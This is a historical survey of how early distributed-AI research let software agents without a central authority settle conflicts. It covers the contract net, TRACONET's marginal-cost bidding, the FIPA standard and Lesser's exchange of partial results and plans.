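# Conflict resolution among distributed agents with no central authority: the strategies of early distributed artificial intelligence and what became of them

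## Agents with no superior, and how their conflicts arise

Distributed artificial intelligence (DAI), a field formed around 1980, studied problem solving by several agents. An agent is a program or machine that senses, decides and acts on its own local information, such as the software that runs one region of a telephone network or a robot on a factory floor. Agents that share an environment interfere with each other. From the late 1970s, DAI researchers looked for ways to let the agents resolve these conflicts themselves, with none of them in command. Over two decades they tried bidding for tasks, exchange of partial plans, rules about who gives way, bargaining, mediation, arbitration and binding commitments.

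Twenty-two people attended the first workshop on distributed AI (DAI) in June 1980. In *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI*, Davis (1980) described a field for problems that do not suit a single problem solver or machine. Davis distinguished it from distributed processing, where a central site does most of the work and the remote machines only collect data, because DAI was to distribute control as well. Nils Nilsson of the research institute SRI International reported that people kept asking why anyone would build several cooperating intelligences before anyone had built one. He answered that a sufficiently intelligent system might have to consist of loosely coupled parts anyway.

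### Why no agent was in charge

Suppose a telephone network has an eastern and a western region, each run by its own controller program. A cable breaks, leaving one free circuit between the regions, and each controller needs it to reconnect a customer. The obvious remedy is a superior, a third program that monitors both regions and decides which controller gets the circuit.

Jennings granted in *Commitments and conventions* (1993) that the easiest way to get orderly behaviour is to give one agent a wider picture, since no sizeable community can keep all its members fully informed. But keeping even that one agent up to date can swamp the available bandwidth, the agent becomes a bottleneck, and if it fails the other agents are useless. Central control is also slow, because reports have to travel up and orders back down, a point Durfee, Lesser and Corkill made in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed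 Problem Solving* (1989) about a class of tasks that includes air traffic control and the allocation of capacity in long-distance communication networks.

A superior may also know too little. Polat (1993), in *A Negotiation Platform for Cooperating Multi-Agent Systems*, objected that a mediator, or any single member of a team of specialists, lacks the detailed knowledge to decide well outside its own expertise. Sometimes nobody can appoint a superior at all. Schupeta (1992), in *Main Topics of DAI*, gave the example of the worldwide banking system, which runs day and night and of which no one can have a complete view even in principle. When one company's purchasing program negotiates with another's sales program, neither company is likely to let the other's program decide.

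Some of these arguments have held up better than others. In 1980 Davis argued that computing was much cheaper than communicating and seemed likely to remain so. Faster links weaken that argument. They do less to weaken a finding by Corkill and Lesser, reported by Durfee and colleagues, that even in a network of modest size, working out the best activity for every agent takes far more computation and communication than the improvement justifies. The argument from separate owners does not depend on hardware. Against distribution, Jennings warned that spreading small tasks over several machines can take more resources than doing them in one place.

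Without a superior, a group of agents loses global coherence, meaning that locally chosen actions fit together less well as a solution for the whole group. Davis (1982), in *Report on the Second Workshop on Distributed AI*, noted that once designers distribute control, it is less clear how to ensure cooperative behaviour, and that the agents' partial views of the world may contradict one another. Jennings listed the symptoms: agents distract each other with misleading information, compete for things they cannot share, and repeat or unwittingly undo each other's work.

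Agents are non-hierarchical when none of them has standing authority to command the others. The two controllers could agree that the eastern one will allocate circuits until the cable is repaired and still be non-hierarchical, because that authority comes from their agreement, covers one matter and ends with it. Early designs relied heavily on temporary authority of this kind. Durfee and colleagues suggested small groups, each with a leader and at least one other member that holds the leader's information in case the leader drops out. In the task-sharing scheme that Davis and Reid Smith presented in 1980, the agent that hands out a task is the "manager" and the agent that takes it on is the "contractor", but a contractor that passes on part of the work becomes a manager too. In RAND Corporation simulations in the early 1980s, aircraft likewise chose one among themselves to plan for the others.

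### One shared goal, or several owners

Davis assumed in 1980 that the agents were "perfectly willing to accommodate one another". Researchers came to call this the benevolence assumption, meaning that agents help one another whenever asked because they share a goal. It underlies distributed problem solving, the branch of DAI in which designers build the agents to serve one shared goal. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that may have different owners and goals. Since the 1990s, "multi-agent systems" has also been the name of the whole field, which causes some confusion in reading the older literature. The field was already moving away from the assumption of a shared goal by August 1991, when the organisers of the workshop *Modeling Autonomous Agents and Multi Agent Worlds* described "classical" DAI as mainly concerned with a common global goal.

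Whether agents share goals changes the nature of their conflicts. If one telephone company owns both controllers, their conflict over the circuit comes from timing and partial views, and exchanging information can resolve it. The eastern controller reports that its customer is a hospital, the western one reports a bank, and the bank waits. If two rival companies own the controllers, each does better by describing its own customer as a hospital. More messages do not help, because neither controller has reason to believe the other. Jeffrey Rosenschein criticized the benevolence assumption, that agents will help one another, on such grounds from 1985.

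In *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994), Durfee and Rosenschein tried and failed to draw an exact line between the two fields. They considered three possible tests: benevolence, a common goal and a single designer. The common-goal test has trouble with PERSUADER, a program that dealt with labour contracts, because the union's and the employer's agents both want a contract but want very different things in it. An observer could not classify a system by watching it either, since agents with a common goal may still work at cross purposes. Durfee and Rosenschein compared them to people who try so hard to help that they get in each other's way. The distinction is probably best read as one about what a designer may assume. In distributed problem solving, the designer can count on agents to be honest and do as they promise, while in a multi-agent system the designer has to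 give them a reason to.

### What counts as a conflict

Agents are in conflict when their current plans, goals, claims on resources or beliefs are incompatible. *Conflict Resolution Between Agents* (Srikanth, 1989) defines this more formally. Two agents share a problem, each puts constraints on the answer, and they are in conflict when no answer satisfies all the constraints. In Srikanth's example, a finance manager allots $2 million to the marketing department, the marketing manager needs $5 million, and the two must agree. Agents resolve a conflict by adjusting constraints, usually on both sides, until some answer satisfies them all. For the telephone controllers, the constraints are that the eastern customer gets the circuit, that the western customer gets the circuit, and that the circuit carries one customer at a time. Relaxing any one of these would resolve the conflict.

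Conflict in this sense doesn't require ill will. *A Survey of Empirical Studies of Conflict* (Easterbrook, Beck and colleagues, 1993) reviewed research on human groups and concluded that conflict can arise whether or not people are cooperating. Polat described a computer specialist and a manager who share the goal of choosing a computer system for their company. The specialist recommends a Unix workstation for its networking and graphics, while the manager recommends a cheaper DOS machine that the other managers already know how to use. Schupeta argued that if all the agents had the same knowledge and reasoned in the same way, they would all do the same thing, and there would be little point in having several. On this view, a designer should want some disagreement and a way to deal with it.

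Two agents that both need the last free circuit have a conflict over a resource. In a conflict over plans, both agents could get what they want by other means. For example, if the eastern controller intends to route traffic tonight through a switch that the western controller intends to shut down for repair, moving the repair to tomorrow satisfies both. Rescheduling cannot resolve a conflict over goals, such as when one owner wants the last circuit always in use and the other wants it always idle as a reserve.

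The remaining kind of conflict concerns beliefs. A belief is a statement that an agent treats as true when it decides what to do. If the eastern controller's data show the circuit working and the western controller's data show it dead, they will make incompatible plans even with identical goals. Schupeta separated cases that need different treatment. If one agent lacks a fact that the other has, the other only has to share it. If their beliefs contradict each other, sharing them is not enough, and one agent must persuade the other by argument, or both must use a priority fixed beforehand or some higher-level procedure. Agents may also hold the same belief with different confidence, or store their knowledge in forms that the others cannot read.

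Conflicts of any kind can be direct or indirect. In a direct conflict, the agents' actions or claims exclude each other. Jennings gave the example of two mobile robots that try to pass through one narrow exit at the same moment. In an indirect conflict, one agent's choice spoils the conditions on which another relies, although the two never claim the same thing. Jennings illustrated interdependence in general with house building, where decisions about the size and position of rooms affect the wiring and plumbing. In the telephone network, an eastern controller could route its customer through a third region and fill a switch there that the western controller was counting on. Indirect conflicts are harder to catch because each agent finds nothing wrong with its own plan.

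Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999), in *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems*, pointed out that an agent's deal with one neighbour affects its own work and its deals with other neighbours, so it also needs a way to settle conflicts within itself.

### Ways to settle the matter of the circuit

Schupeta divided methods of resolution into those that rest on power, where one agent dominates another, and those that rest on procedures the agents have agreed on. Agents without a superior have only the agreed procedures. For the two controllers they look like this:

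- Under a fixed rule, the circuit goes to the eastern region on even dates and to the western region on odd ones.
- If one agent replans, the western controller drops its claim and looks for a longer route through a third region.
- If they bargain, the western controller gives up the circuit now in return for first claim on the next one that comes free.
- If they call a third party, the controller of a neighbouring region with no stake in the matter hears both and proposes a division of the hours, or decides who gets the circuit.
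- If they rely on an earlier commitment, the eastern controller takes the circuit because the western one pledged an hour ago to leave it free.

A commitment is an agent's pledge to do something, which other agents may rely on in their own planning. A convention is a rule, known to all the agents, that specifies what to do in a type of situation or when an agent may drop a commitment. Negotiation is an exchange of proposals and information by which agents seek an agreement, though early authors also used the word for bidding on tasks, which involves much less give and take. A third party mediates if the disputants may refuse its proposals, and arbitrates if its decision binds them.

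Jennings argues that agents need both commitments, which are pledges, and conventions, which are rules for reconsidering them. Commitments make agents predictable, but an agent that kept every commitment regardless could not adapt when circumstances changed. If the western controller's own emergency line fails after it has made the pledge, a convention must determine whether the controller is released and whether it must warn its neighbour.

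Polat observed that if agents share rules for handling conflicts, designers must rebuild those rules whenever an agent joins, leaves or revises its methods. Polat therefore gave each agent private knowledge of how to handle conflicts. This makes the group easier to change, but presumably makes each agent harder for the others to predict.

### How to judge a scheme

Of the resources that coordination uses, messages are the easiest to count. The rule about even and odd dates needs none. If every agent in a group of n sends its plan to every other, the total is n(n − 1) messages, which is two for the pair of controllers and ninety for a group of ten. If one of the ten acts as a temporary leader, and the other nine each report to it and receive a reply, the total is eighteen. This largely explains why designers of systems without a permanent leader kept having the agents elect a temporary one.

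The second measure is computing time. A controller that replans has to search for another route, and one that bargains may have to work out the value of many possible deals. The quality of the result is harder to judge. A shared goal provides a single score, such as the number of urgent customers reconnected, and the date rule scores badly whenever the date goes against the hospital. Separate owners have no agreed score, but one can still ask whether another outcome would have served one owner better without hurting the other.

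A scheme should also be certain to end. Two controllers may both give up the circuit, find it free, claim it, detect the clash and give it up again, and so on for as long as they act in step. The scheme needs a way to break this cycle, such as a fixed order among the agents or a limit on the number of rounds.

Finally, rules differ in how well they resist lying. Giving priority to the more urgent customer works well if agents are honest, but dishonest agents can exaggerate the urgency. The date rule needs no information from the agents, so they have nothing to lie about.

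No scheme does best on all counts. Durfee and colleagues argued that designers should aim for acceptable performance overall, because maximizing one measure, such as speed, rules out others, such as sending few messages or surviving hardware failures. They added that coordination must not use more computing and communication than it saves. According to Durfee and Rosenschein, the two branches of DAI also ran different tests. Researchers in distributed problem solving varied the environment by losing or delaying messages and disabling agents, then measured how long the remaining agents took to find the answer. Researchers on multi-agent systems varied the agents, asking what manipulative or insincere ones could get away with, and tended to leave out network failures. Good response times in distributed problem solving therefore apply to truthful agents, while multi-agent results about lying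 agents usually depend on every message arriving.

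## Tasks shared out by announcement and bid, 1977–1983

In Davis and Smith's contract net, a manager agent announces a task, collects bids from other agents and awards the task to the bidder it judges most suitable, which becomes the contractor. Smith first published the idea in *The Contract Net* (1977), a single page in a conference volume, and set out the message formats in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). Davis and Smith explained the reasoning behind the scheme in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1981 memo that became a journal article in 1983.

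Smith credited the Distributed Computing System, a network of the early 1970s, with an earlier form of bidding. A machine with a process to run sent the others a request for quotations, giving the name of the process and the memory it needed, and they replied with the amount of memory they had spare. Smith pointed out that an agent's suitability for a task can depend on more than spare memory. In the contract net, the designer decides what a bid must contain for each type of task.

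### From announcement to report

A manager's announcement has four main parts, shown here with the contents that one manager used to recruit sensors in a simulated surveillance network:

- The eligibility specification gives the conditions for bidding. A bidder had to have a sensor and be located in the manager's area.
- The task abstraction is a short description that lets agents rank the task against others. It gave the type of task, "signal", and the manager's position.
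- The bid specification tells bidders what to include. The manager asked for the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.
- The expiration time is the deadline for bids.

Agents listen to announcements while they work and rank those they are eligible for. An agent that falls idle may bid on the task it ranks highest, or wait in case a better one comes along. The manager ranks the bids as they arrive and can award the task as soon as one is satisfactory. If the deadline passes without a satisfactory bid, the manager can take the best it has, wait, or announce the task again. The award message contains the data the contractor needs to start. The contractor sends back interim reports if the manager requests them, and a final report with the result.

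A contractor can also split its task and subcontract the parts. This creates a hierarchy that follows the division of the work, so the same agent may be above another for one task and below it for the next. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. If a manager ends a contract, the contractor stops work and ends all its subcontracts.

### The surveillance network

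Smith and Davis illustrated the scheme with a network of sensing and processing agents that were spread over a large area and had to maintain a map of the ships or aircraft passing through it. Each agent knew its own position but not those of the others.

One agent, the monitor, first announces the task of mapping an area. Bidders reply with their positions, which the monitor uses to divide the region into areas of roughly equal size and pick a contractor for each. The area contractors then announce the task of grouping related sounds, such as the frequencies that one vehicle's machinery gives off. The agents that win those contracts need sensors to supply the sounds, so they announce the signal task described above.

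Sensor agents and managers then choose each other by different criteria. A sensor agent ranks the announcements by distance, since communication is easier over short distances, and bids to the nearest manager just before the deadline. The manager chooses bids that give it sensors of various types, well spread over its area. In the sample messages, agent 42 offers two sensors of type S and one of type T, and the manager accepts only the two of type S.

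Once the network is running, a sensor agent that picks up a new sound reports it to its manager, which adds the sound to a known group or starts a new one. When a new group appears, the area contractor asks the agents already tracking vehicles whether the group could belong to one of theirs. If not, the area contractor finds an agent to track the new vehicle. That agent announces two tasks, classifying the vehicle and locating it. Locating it takes only simple triangulation, so that task goes to the first bidder.

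The same software can set up the network for many different numbers and positions of agents, the advantage Smith and Davis stressed. The monitor starts the process and assembles the final map, but does not direct the agents in between. But all of this ran in simulation, without real signal processing, and Smith and Davis said they chose some unusual assumptions to display the scheme's abilities in one short example. The simulation is good evidence that the scheme can work, but it doesn't show how the scheme compares with other ways of assigning the same tasks.

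### Why call it negotiation?

Smith and Davis defined negotiation as a discussion in which interested parties exchange information and come to an agreement. In their account, information flows both ways, each party evaluates it from its own perspective, and the parties reach agreement by mutual selection, with bidders choosing among tasks and managers choosing among bidders.

They were contrasting the contract net with ordinary programming, where the programmer decides in advance which subroutine a call will run. Some AI languages of the 1970s let the calling program choose among several candidate subroutines, but the candidates still had no choice. If tasks were instead posted on a central board for idle agents to pick from, only the agents doing the work would choose. In the contract net both sides choose, and either can wait if it finds nothing on offer good enough.

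This is still a limited form of negotiation. A bidder can ask for data or a procedure it lacks, but it cannot offer to do half the task or a different one. Smith and Davis acknowledged that their agents settled only "who is to do it", and they were looking for ways to negotiate "what is to be done" as well. In *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten* (1992), Durfee credited contracting with the rudiments of negotiation.

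### The conflicts it leaves alone

The contract net deals with conflicts about who does what. It keeps several agents from unknowingly taking up the same task, and it gives an overloaded agent a way to find help. For the two telephone controllers that both need the last free circuit, it might find a third region that can carry one of the calls. If there is no such region, no bids arrive, and the controllers still conflict over the circuit.

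The contract net does not check whether contractors' plans are compatible. Two agents in the surveillance network might hold valid contracts to track different vehicles, but each need the same sensor turned towards its own vehicle. The announcements and bids would not reveal the conflict. Smith and Davis did not assume that anyone had a map of how the subproblems interact, and they warned that without one the agents may overlook necessary interactions. They recommended the contract net for problems that divide into fairly independent tasks, where such conflicts should be rare.

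The contract net also did not address conflicting beliefs. Smith and Davis thought that agents with contradictory views of a situation could resolve them by sharing partial results, but had not yet studied this adequately. They assumed that agents were willing to help. Agents that share a goal may still disagree, like Durfee's specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing, who all want to make a good, profitable car but have different ideas of how. A contract net could assign each of them part of the work, but it could not settle their disagreement.

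### When good awards add up badly

The contract net can give a poor result even in deciding who does what. Suppose two agents, X and Y, can each hold only one of two tasks, at the following costs.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 2 | 3 |
| Agent Y | 4 | 9 |

The manager announces task 1 first. X bids 2 and Y bids 4, so X gets the task. When the manager announces task 2, X is no longer available, so Y gets it with a bid of 9. The total is 2 + 9 = 11. If Y had done task 1 and X task 2, the total would have been 4 + 3 = 7.

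Each award went to the lowest-cost agent available at the time, so neither was a mistake in itself. The first award, however, made X unavailable for task 2, and the bids for task 1 didn't show how valuable X would be there. Announcing the tasks in the opposite order happens to give the best result, but a manager that doesn't know which tasks are coming cannot choose the order. The possible loss also has no limit. If Y's cost for task 2 were 90, the awards would cost 92 and the best allocation would still cost 7.

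In Smith and Davis's version of this example, two managers award tasks at the same time. Manager A rates X's bid at 0.9 and Y's at 0.8, while manager B rates X at 0.8 and Y at only 0.2. Both prefer X, but the ratings add up to 1.1 if A gets X and B gets Y, and to 1.6 if A settles for Y and B gets X. Smith and Davis compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison seems loose, because A loses a little by giving way and gets nothing in return. The managers serve the same overall goal, so their problem is a lack of information about each other's alternatives, not a conflict of interest.

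They could get that information by consulting each other before every award, but this would take time and could saturate the channel. Smith and Davis preferred to accept some bad matches, and reported that these did not seriously degrade overall performance in a small set of experiments, though they gave no figures. Timing can also reduce performance, because an idle agent can choose only among the announcements it has heard so far, and the ideal task may be announced just after it bids. Smith and Davis considered this unavoidable when nobody knows beforehand what tasks will arise.

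### Binding bids and message traffic

Bids in the contract net are binding, and an agent may have several outstanding at once. It can therefore win more than one task, which it queues and does in order of arrival while other agents may stand idle. Smith considered two ways to prevent this. Agents could be allowed to refuse awards, but this would add at least one message per contract. Alternatively, each agent could be limited to one outstanding bid, but it would then sit idle until the deadline passed, possibly only to find that it had lost. Notifying the losers would shorten that wait in some cases, but would probably increase traffic a great deal.

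Smith kept binding bids and called the choice tentative. Later designs let a contractor back out by paying a penalty.

Much of the protocol limits message traffic. With ten agents, a task can take twelve messages: one broadcast announcement, nine bids, an award and a final report. If the eligibility conditions rule out all but three of the other agents, the total falls to six. A manager that already knows the right agent can skip the announcement and send it an award directly, which the agent may refuse.

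A manager that receives no bids cannot tell whether the other agents are busy, uninterested or incapable. It can therefore demand an immediate response, and agents reply that they are busy, are ineligible or gave the task a low ranking. If all are busy, the manager tries again later, and if all are ineligible, it can loosen the eligibility conditions. For times when the whole network is overloaded, Smith reversed the process, so that an idle agent broadcasts its availability and managers with waiting tasks send it work. Researchers were still studying how to run the managers' side in very large systems in 2008, when Sugawara, Kurihara and colleagues proposed an adaptive policy in *Adaptive Manager-side Control Policy in Contract Net Protocol for Massively Multi-Agent Systems*.

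The scheme also relies on honest bidders and, as Durfee noted, on the benevolence assumption. Smith's agents receive no payment, so an agent that works for a different owner has no reason to bid. If it does bid, the manager has no obvious way to check the agent's claims about itself.

### Bidding by marginal cost

The contract net also left open how an agent should work out its bid. Sandholm (1993) proposed basing it on marginal cost, the extra cost of adding a task to the work an agent already has. If c(T) is the lowest cost at which an agent can do a set of tasks T, then the marginal cost of adding tasks S to T is c(T ∪ S) − c(T). An agent saves c(T) − c(T without S) by handing S to another agent. A contract is worth making whenever the manager's saving exceeds the contractor's extra cost.

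Sandholm applied the contract net to trucking in a program called TRACONET, where each agent represented a dispatch centre with its own vehicles and deliveries. Suppose that one centre would save 40 by dropping a delivery, and that another, whose truck passes nearby, could add it for 12. The first centre announces the delivery with a maximum price of 40, the second bids 12, and under the rule in Sandholm's main experiment the price is the midpoint, 26. Each centre gains 14, so the agents have a reason to trade even without the shared goal that the original contract net assumed.

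Marginal cost is hard to compute because an agent with other bids outstanding does not know what work it will have. Winning another delivery in the same town would make this one cheaper, while winning one that fills the truck would make it more expensive. With three bids outstanding, there are eight possible outcomes. An agent can bid safely, at the highest marginal cost among these outcomes, or opportunistically, at the lowest. Computing either exactly takes too long, so TRACONET estimated the cost of inserting the delivery into the current routes as if none of the other bids would succeed. As a result, an agent sometimes had to take on a delivery at a loss. Smith had rejected sending messages to losing bidders, but Sandholm added them because an agent that knows it has lost can price its next bid more accurately.

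The test used a week of real vehicle and delivery data from five centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. Sandholm reported considerable savings in transport costs. Costs fell steadily for every centre when each agent could have only one announcement and one bid outstanding. Allowing many of each made costs fall faster per round of negotiation, but with occasional rises. An early version became congested because announcements arrived faster than agents could check them against their outstanding bids, so Sandholm had agents ignore announcements older than a set limit.

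TRACONET could also bundle deliveries. Suppose a centre sends a truck to a remote village with two deliveries. Handing one to another centre saves almost nothing, since the truck still has to go there, but handing over both saves the whole trip. If the centre announces them one at a time, it can offer only a tiny price for each, so nobody will take them, but another centre might take the pair. Choosing good bundles is hard, and Sandholm used rules of thumb, such as pairing deliveries that are next to each other on a route. The same problem came up later in auctions for robots.

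Marginal-cost bidding alone does not fix the two-task example. TRACONET's agents could pass on tasks they had won, so a bad allocation was not necessarily final. But if X holds task 1, Y holds task 2 and neither can hold two, the agents would have to swap. X's cost would rise from 2 to 3 and Y's would fall from 9 to 4, so if Y paid X 3, each would be better off by 2. A TRACONET bidder could respond only to the set of tasks announced and could not propose an exchange. Sandholm recognised that agents can run out of profitable contracts of a given size before reaching the best allocation, and left counterproposals and contracts among more than two agents for future work.

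Agents can also gain by misreporting their costs or savings. In the trucking example, a centre whose true cost is 12 could bid 30, which would raise the price to 35 and its gain from 14 to 23. The announcing centre can likewise understate its saving. In *Contract Net Task Allocation*, Vidal appealed to Adam Smith to justify marginal-cost bids, arguing that agents will eventually converge to them. That argument depends on competition, and there may not be enough of it around a village with only two dispatch centres nearby.

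### The FIPA standard

The contract net became a standard through the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association of companies and universities that wrote specifications to let agents from different makers work together. FIPA (2000) defined the opening message, a "call for proposals", as containing the action to be done and the preconditions on it. The specification of the whole exchange was a preliminary draft in August 2000, had experimental status by 2001 (FIPA 2001), and became a standard in December 2002.

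In the FIPA version, agents reply to the call with a proposal or an explicit refusal, and the agent that issued the call then accepts or rejects each proposal. The contractor reports completion or failure. The explicit refusals and rejections remove much of the guesswork about what silence means, but they require extra messages, which Smith had chosen to avoid. In the group of ten agents with three able to do the task, Smith's version takes six messages, counting the call as one broadcast. The FIPA version takes fourteen if everyone answers, because it adds six refusals and two rejections.

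In an iterated version, the manager can call for new proposals instead of accepting any of the first ones. Agents can then improve their offers, which brings the exchange closer to bargaining. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, supports both versions through its *ContractNetInitiator*. The toolkit handles the order of the messages, but the programmer still has to write the code that evaluates proposals, much as Smith had left evaluation to the user.

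Under the request and query protocols that FIPA (2002) made standards, an agent may reply at any point that it has not understood a message, which may end the exchange and void any commitments made in it. The agent that started an exchange may also cancel it, on terms acceptable to both sides. FIPA expressly left it to designers to decide the effects of cancelling an action and how to handle nested protocols. This matters a good deal for a contract net with subcontractors, where a cancellation at the top has to reach agents that the original manager may never have dealt with.

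## Exchanging partial results and plans, 1980–1999

The contract net suits tasks that an agent can finish alone with the data it has. Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill, at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, worked on problems where this is impossible. For example, an agent in a sensor network may detect only part of an aircraft's path and need a neighbouring agent's data to tell the aircraft from an echo. Around 1980, systems usually gave every agent all the data it needed before it started work, but this took a lot of bandwidth and kept agents waiting. Lesser and Corkill proposed that agents start with whatever data they have, send each other tentative conclusions, and revise their own as others arrive.

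They called this approach "functionally accurate, cooperative" (FA/C) problem solving. "Functionally accurate" means that the final answer must be acceptable, even though agents may exchange wrong results on the way to it. According to Lesser's *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (1991), the approach was intended to let agents send fewer messages, because a conclusion is shorter than the raw data behind it, and spend less time idle. The process that corrects mistaken conclusions was also meant to compensate for failed sensors and lost messages. However, each agent needs more elaborate software than it would on its own, because it has to keep rival explanations open. Lesser expected that limiting messages would still be worthwhile with faster networks, because agents also spend computing time choosing what to send and fitting what they receive into their own knowledge.

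### Two agents and one aircraft

Lesser illustrated the approach with two agents, A and B, that monitor overlapping areas with acoustic sensors. An aircraft flies from A's area into B's, and its sound echoes in A's area. A's sensor misses the aircraft at times 4 and 5.

| | Times 1–3 | Time 4 | Times 5–7 | Times 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A detects | the aircraft | the echo | the echo | nothing |
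| Agent B detects | nothing | nothing | the aircraft | the aircraft |

Neither agent knows which signals are echoes. Taken alone, A's seven signals look most like one long echo, so A gets times 1 to 3 wrong. A has reason to doubt this interpretation, because it cannot find a source for the echo. B has the right interpretation but little confidence in it, because B can follow the aircraft for only part of the flight.

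When B sends its track, A can work backwards from it. An aircraft at B's position at time 5 could have been at A's position at time 3, if A's sensor missed it in between. A therefore assigns its first three signals to the aircraft and has to find a new explanation for the other four. B's data on the overlap help confirm that the signals at times 5 to 7 are an echo, and the aircraft is the echo's missing source. Both agents end up with the same track, from time 1 to time 10.

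The agents settle a conflict of belief here, though neither outranks the other. A changes its interpretation because B's track accounts for more of the evidence. Lesser pointed out that letting the better answer override the other would not be enough. A was wrong about the first three signals but right that the rest were an echo, and only A had the data for the start of the flight.

### Three copies of a speech program

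Lesser and Lee Erman first tested the approach on speech, with a program called Hearsay-II. Its independent modules build on one another's guesses about the sounds, words and phrases in a recording. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes it as a product of a five-year research programme sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Lesser and Erman ran three complete copies of the program as agents. Each received one stretch of the recording, and the agents exchanged only their guesses about phrases. They reached the same result as a single copy with the whole recording, slightly faster. Performance declined gradually when the experimenters made the channel lose up to 50% of messages, because the agents could often make up for a lost message by computing more themselves.

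This test ran real software on real speech and simulated only the network, but it was an easy test of the idea. The stretches overlapped so that every word lay completely within at least one agent's data, which spared the agents the worst of the uncertainty that A faced with the aircraft. Speech is also not a task that anyone would naturally spread over several places, as Lesser and Corkill admitted in *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed*.

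The agents also wasted a lot of effort. An agent with noisy data would quickly reach a wrong conclusion and send it out, and agents with better data would then drop their own correct work to build on it, a problem Lesser called distraction. An agent that had already found a good solution for its stretch could not switch to more useful work, so it kept producing worse alternatives. Agents also derived results that others already had.

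Lesser traced these problems to the way the agents handled messages. They treated a result from another agent exactly like one of their own, and had no expectations about what the others were doing. This made them robust, since they could carry on when a message failed to arrive, but it also left them no way to divide up the work.

### The vehicle testbed

Hearsay-II was too slow and too hard to modify for further experiments, so the group built the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, loosely based on the surveillance task that Smith had used for the contract net. It simulated a network of agents that tracked vehicles by sound across a square grid. Sensors could miss a signal, report one that did not exist, or get its position or frequency wrong. The testbed took fifteen to twenty person-years to build and began running in January 1982.

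Lesser and Corkill designed the testbed for measurement. Each agent can solve the whole problem if it receives all the data, so experimenters can compare any network with a single agent. The testbed also holds a hidden copy of the correct answer. Experimenters can use it to check whether a message moved its recipient toward or away from that answer, and to make the agents' knowledge artificially better or worse.

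The first large set of experiments compared two networks. In one, four agents broadcast their results to each other as equals. In the other, a hierarchy, a fifth agent combined the results of the four. Lesser and Corkill also varied whether agents volunteered results or waited for requests, and whether they followed their own priorities or those of other agents. Lesser recalled that the group had expected the hierarchy to do better, but neither network was clearly better in the experiments.

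His explanation was that the agents could not use a wider view. The software merged only tracks that had at least one time in common, so if the agent at the top received one track for times 3 to 5 and another for times 6 to 10, it could not join them. The tie is therefore weak evidence about whether such networks benefit from a superior. The group also had little evidence about scale, because a simulation of ten to twenty agents took three to five hours of computing time and they ran only a few. They expected coordination to matter most in networks of that size and larger.

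Lesser described two early remedies for the wasted effort. One let agents send requests as well as results, and rate a task's importance separately from a result's credibility. An agent could then accept that a neighbour's result was probably right without dropping its own work to follow it up.

The other remedy was a set of fixed policies. For example, designers could give one of two agents priority in the area where their sensors overlapped, or tell an agent to discount results from an unreliable neighbour. These policies brought back some rank in how agents settled their beliefs, although designers assigned it by the quality of an agent's data. The priorities reduced repeated work, but they could delay important results if the preferred agent was busy or had poor data, which was usually impossible to predict.

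### Withdrawing a result that others have used

An agent can save work by dropping any task that a neighbour's result already covers. But that result is tentative, and if the neighbour later loses confidence in it and sends no notice, the agent will never examine the alternatives. Lesser therefore required each agent to report such changes. His group built the mechanism for blocking repeated work into a single-agent version of the testbed, but did not evaluate it with several agents.

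Research on distributed truth maintenance dealt with the general problem, and Lesser noted its close connection to his own work. A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief so that it can withdraw the belief if those reasons fail. With several agents, one agent's belief may depend on another's. Suppose A reports an aircraft leaving its area, and B concludes that the faint signals at its own border come from that aircraft. If A then decides that it heard only noise, B has to find another reason for its conclusion or withdraw it.

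Bridgeland and Huhns published an algorithm in 1990 that keeps each agent's beliefs consistent and makes agents agree on the beliefs they share, while leaving their private beliefs alone. Mason and Johnson's 1989 design lets agents go on disagreeing, and each keeps track of the assumptions behind its conclusions. The choice between them probably depends on what the agents do next. They need to agree if they are about to act together, but they may lose something by agreeing too early if they are still gathering evidence. They could also agree on something false, for example if two agents both mistake an echo for an aircraft.

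Truth maintenance of this kind treats a belief as either held or not held, whereas Lesser's agents hold beliefs with varying confidence. A later system from his group, DRESUN, also recorded why an agent was uncertain. A could note that it knew of no source for its supposed echo and ask B specifically for a source. In the earlier designs, agents mostly exchanged conclusions and had to work out for themselves what these implied.

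Lesser offered intuitions about when such exchanges lead to a correct answer. He thought that agents' first conclusions must be right more often than wrong, or that agents must at least solve enough of the subproblems correctly to give the others something to build on. Their results must also constrain each other strongly enough to expose an error before it spreads. Carver and Lesser (1994), in *A First Step Toward the Formal Analysis of Solution Quality*, acknowledged that thirteen years after the 1981 paper that set out the approach, nobody had formally analysed the quality of the solutions or the conditions for success.

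### Partial global planning

In 1987, Edmund Durfee and Lesser published partial global planning, in which agents tell each other what they intend to work on as well as what they have found. It works as follows:

1. Each agent makes a quick, simplified pass over its data to predict what results it could produce, such as a track from time 1 to time 7. It puts these goals in order and estimates how long each will take and how good the result will be.
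2. The agent sends this summary, without the detailed steps, to the agents that the designers have specified.
3. An agent that receives summaries looks for goals that belong together, such as two tracks that might be the same aircraft, and combines them into a partial global plan.
4. It then looks for a better order of activities. It starts from one order and keeps making changes that improve it until it finds no more, a method known as hill climbing. It schedules the highest-rated shared goal first and fits the others around it.
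5. Each agent follows the plan, monitors its own progress and revises its estimates. If the work departs far enough from the plan, the agents update the plan.

Suppose A and B both hear an aircraft clearly in their overlap, and that processing one time point takes one unit of work. A has data for times 1 to 7 and B for times 5 to 10. Without a plan, they do 7 + 6 = 13 units of work to cover ten time points, and finish after 7 units. If they exchange plans, they can discover that they are working on the same track. A then takes times 1 to 5, B takes times 6 to 10, and they finish after 5 units with no work repeated.

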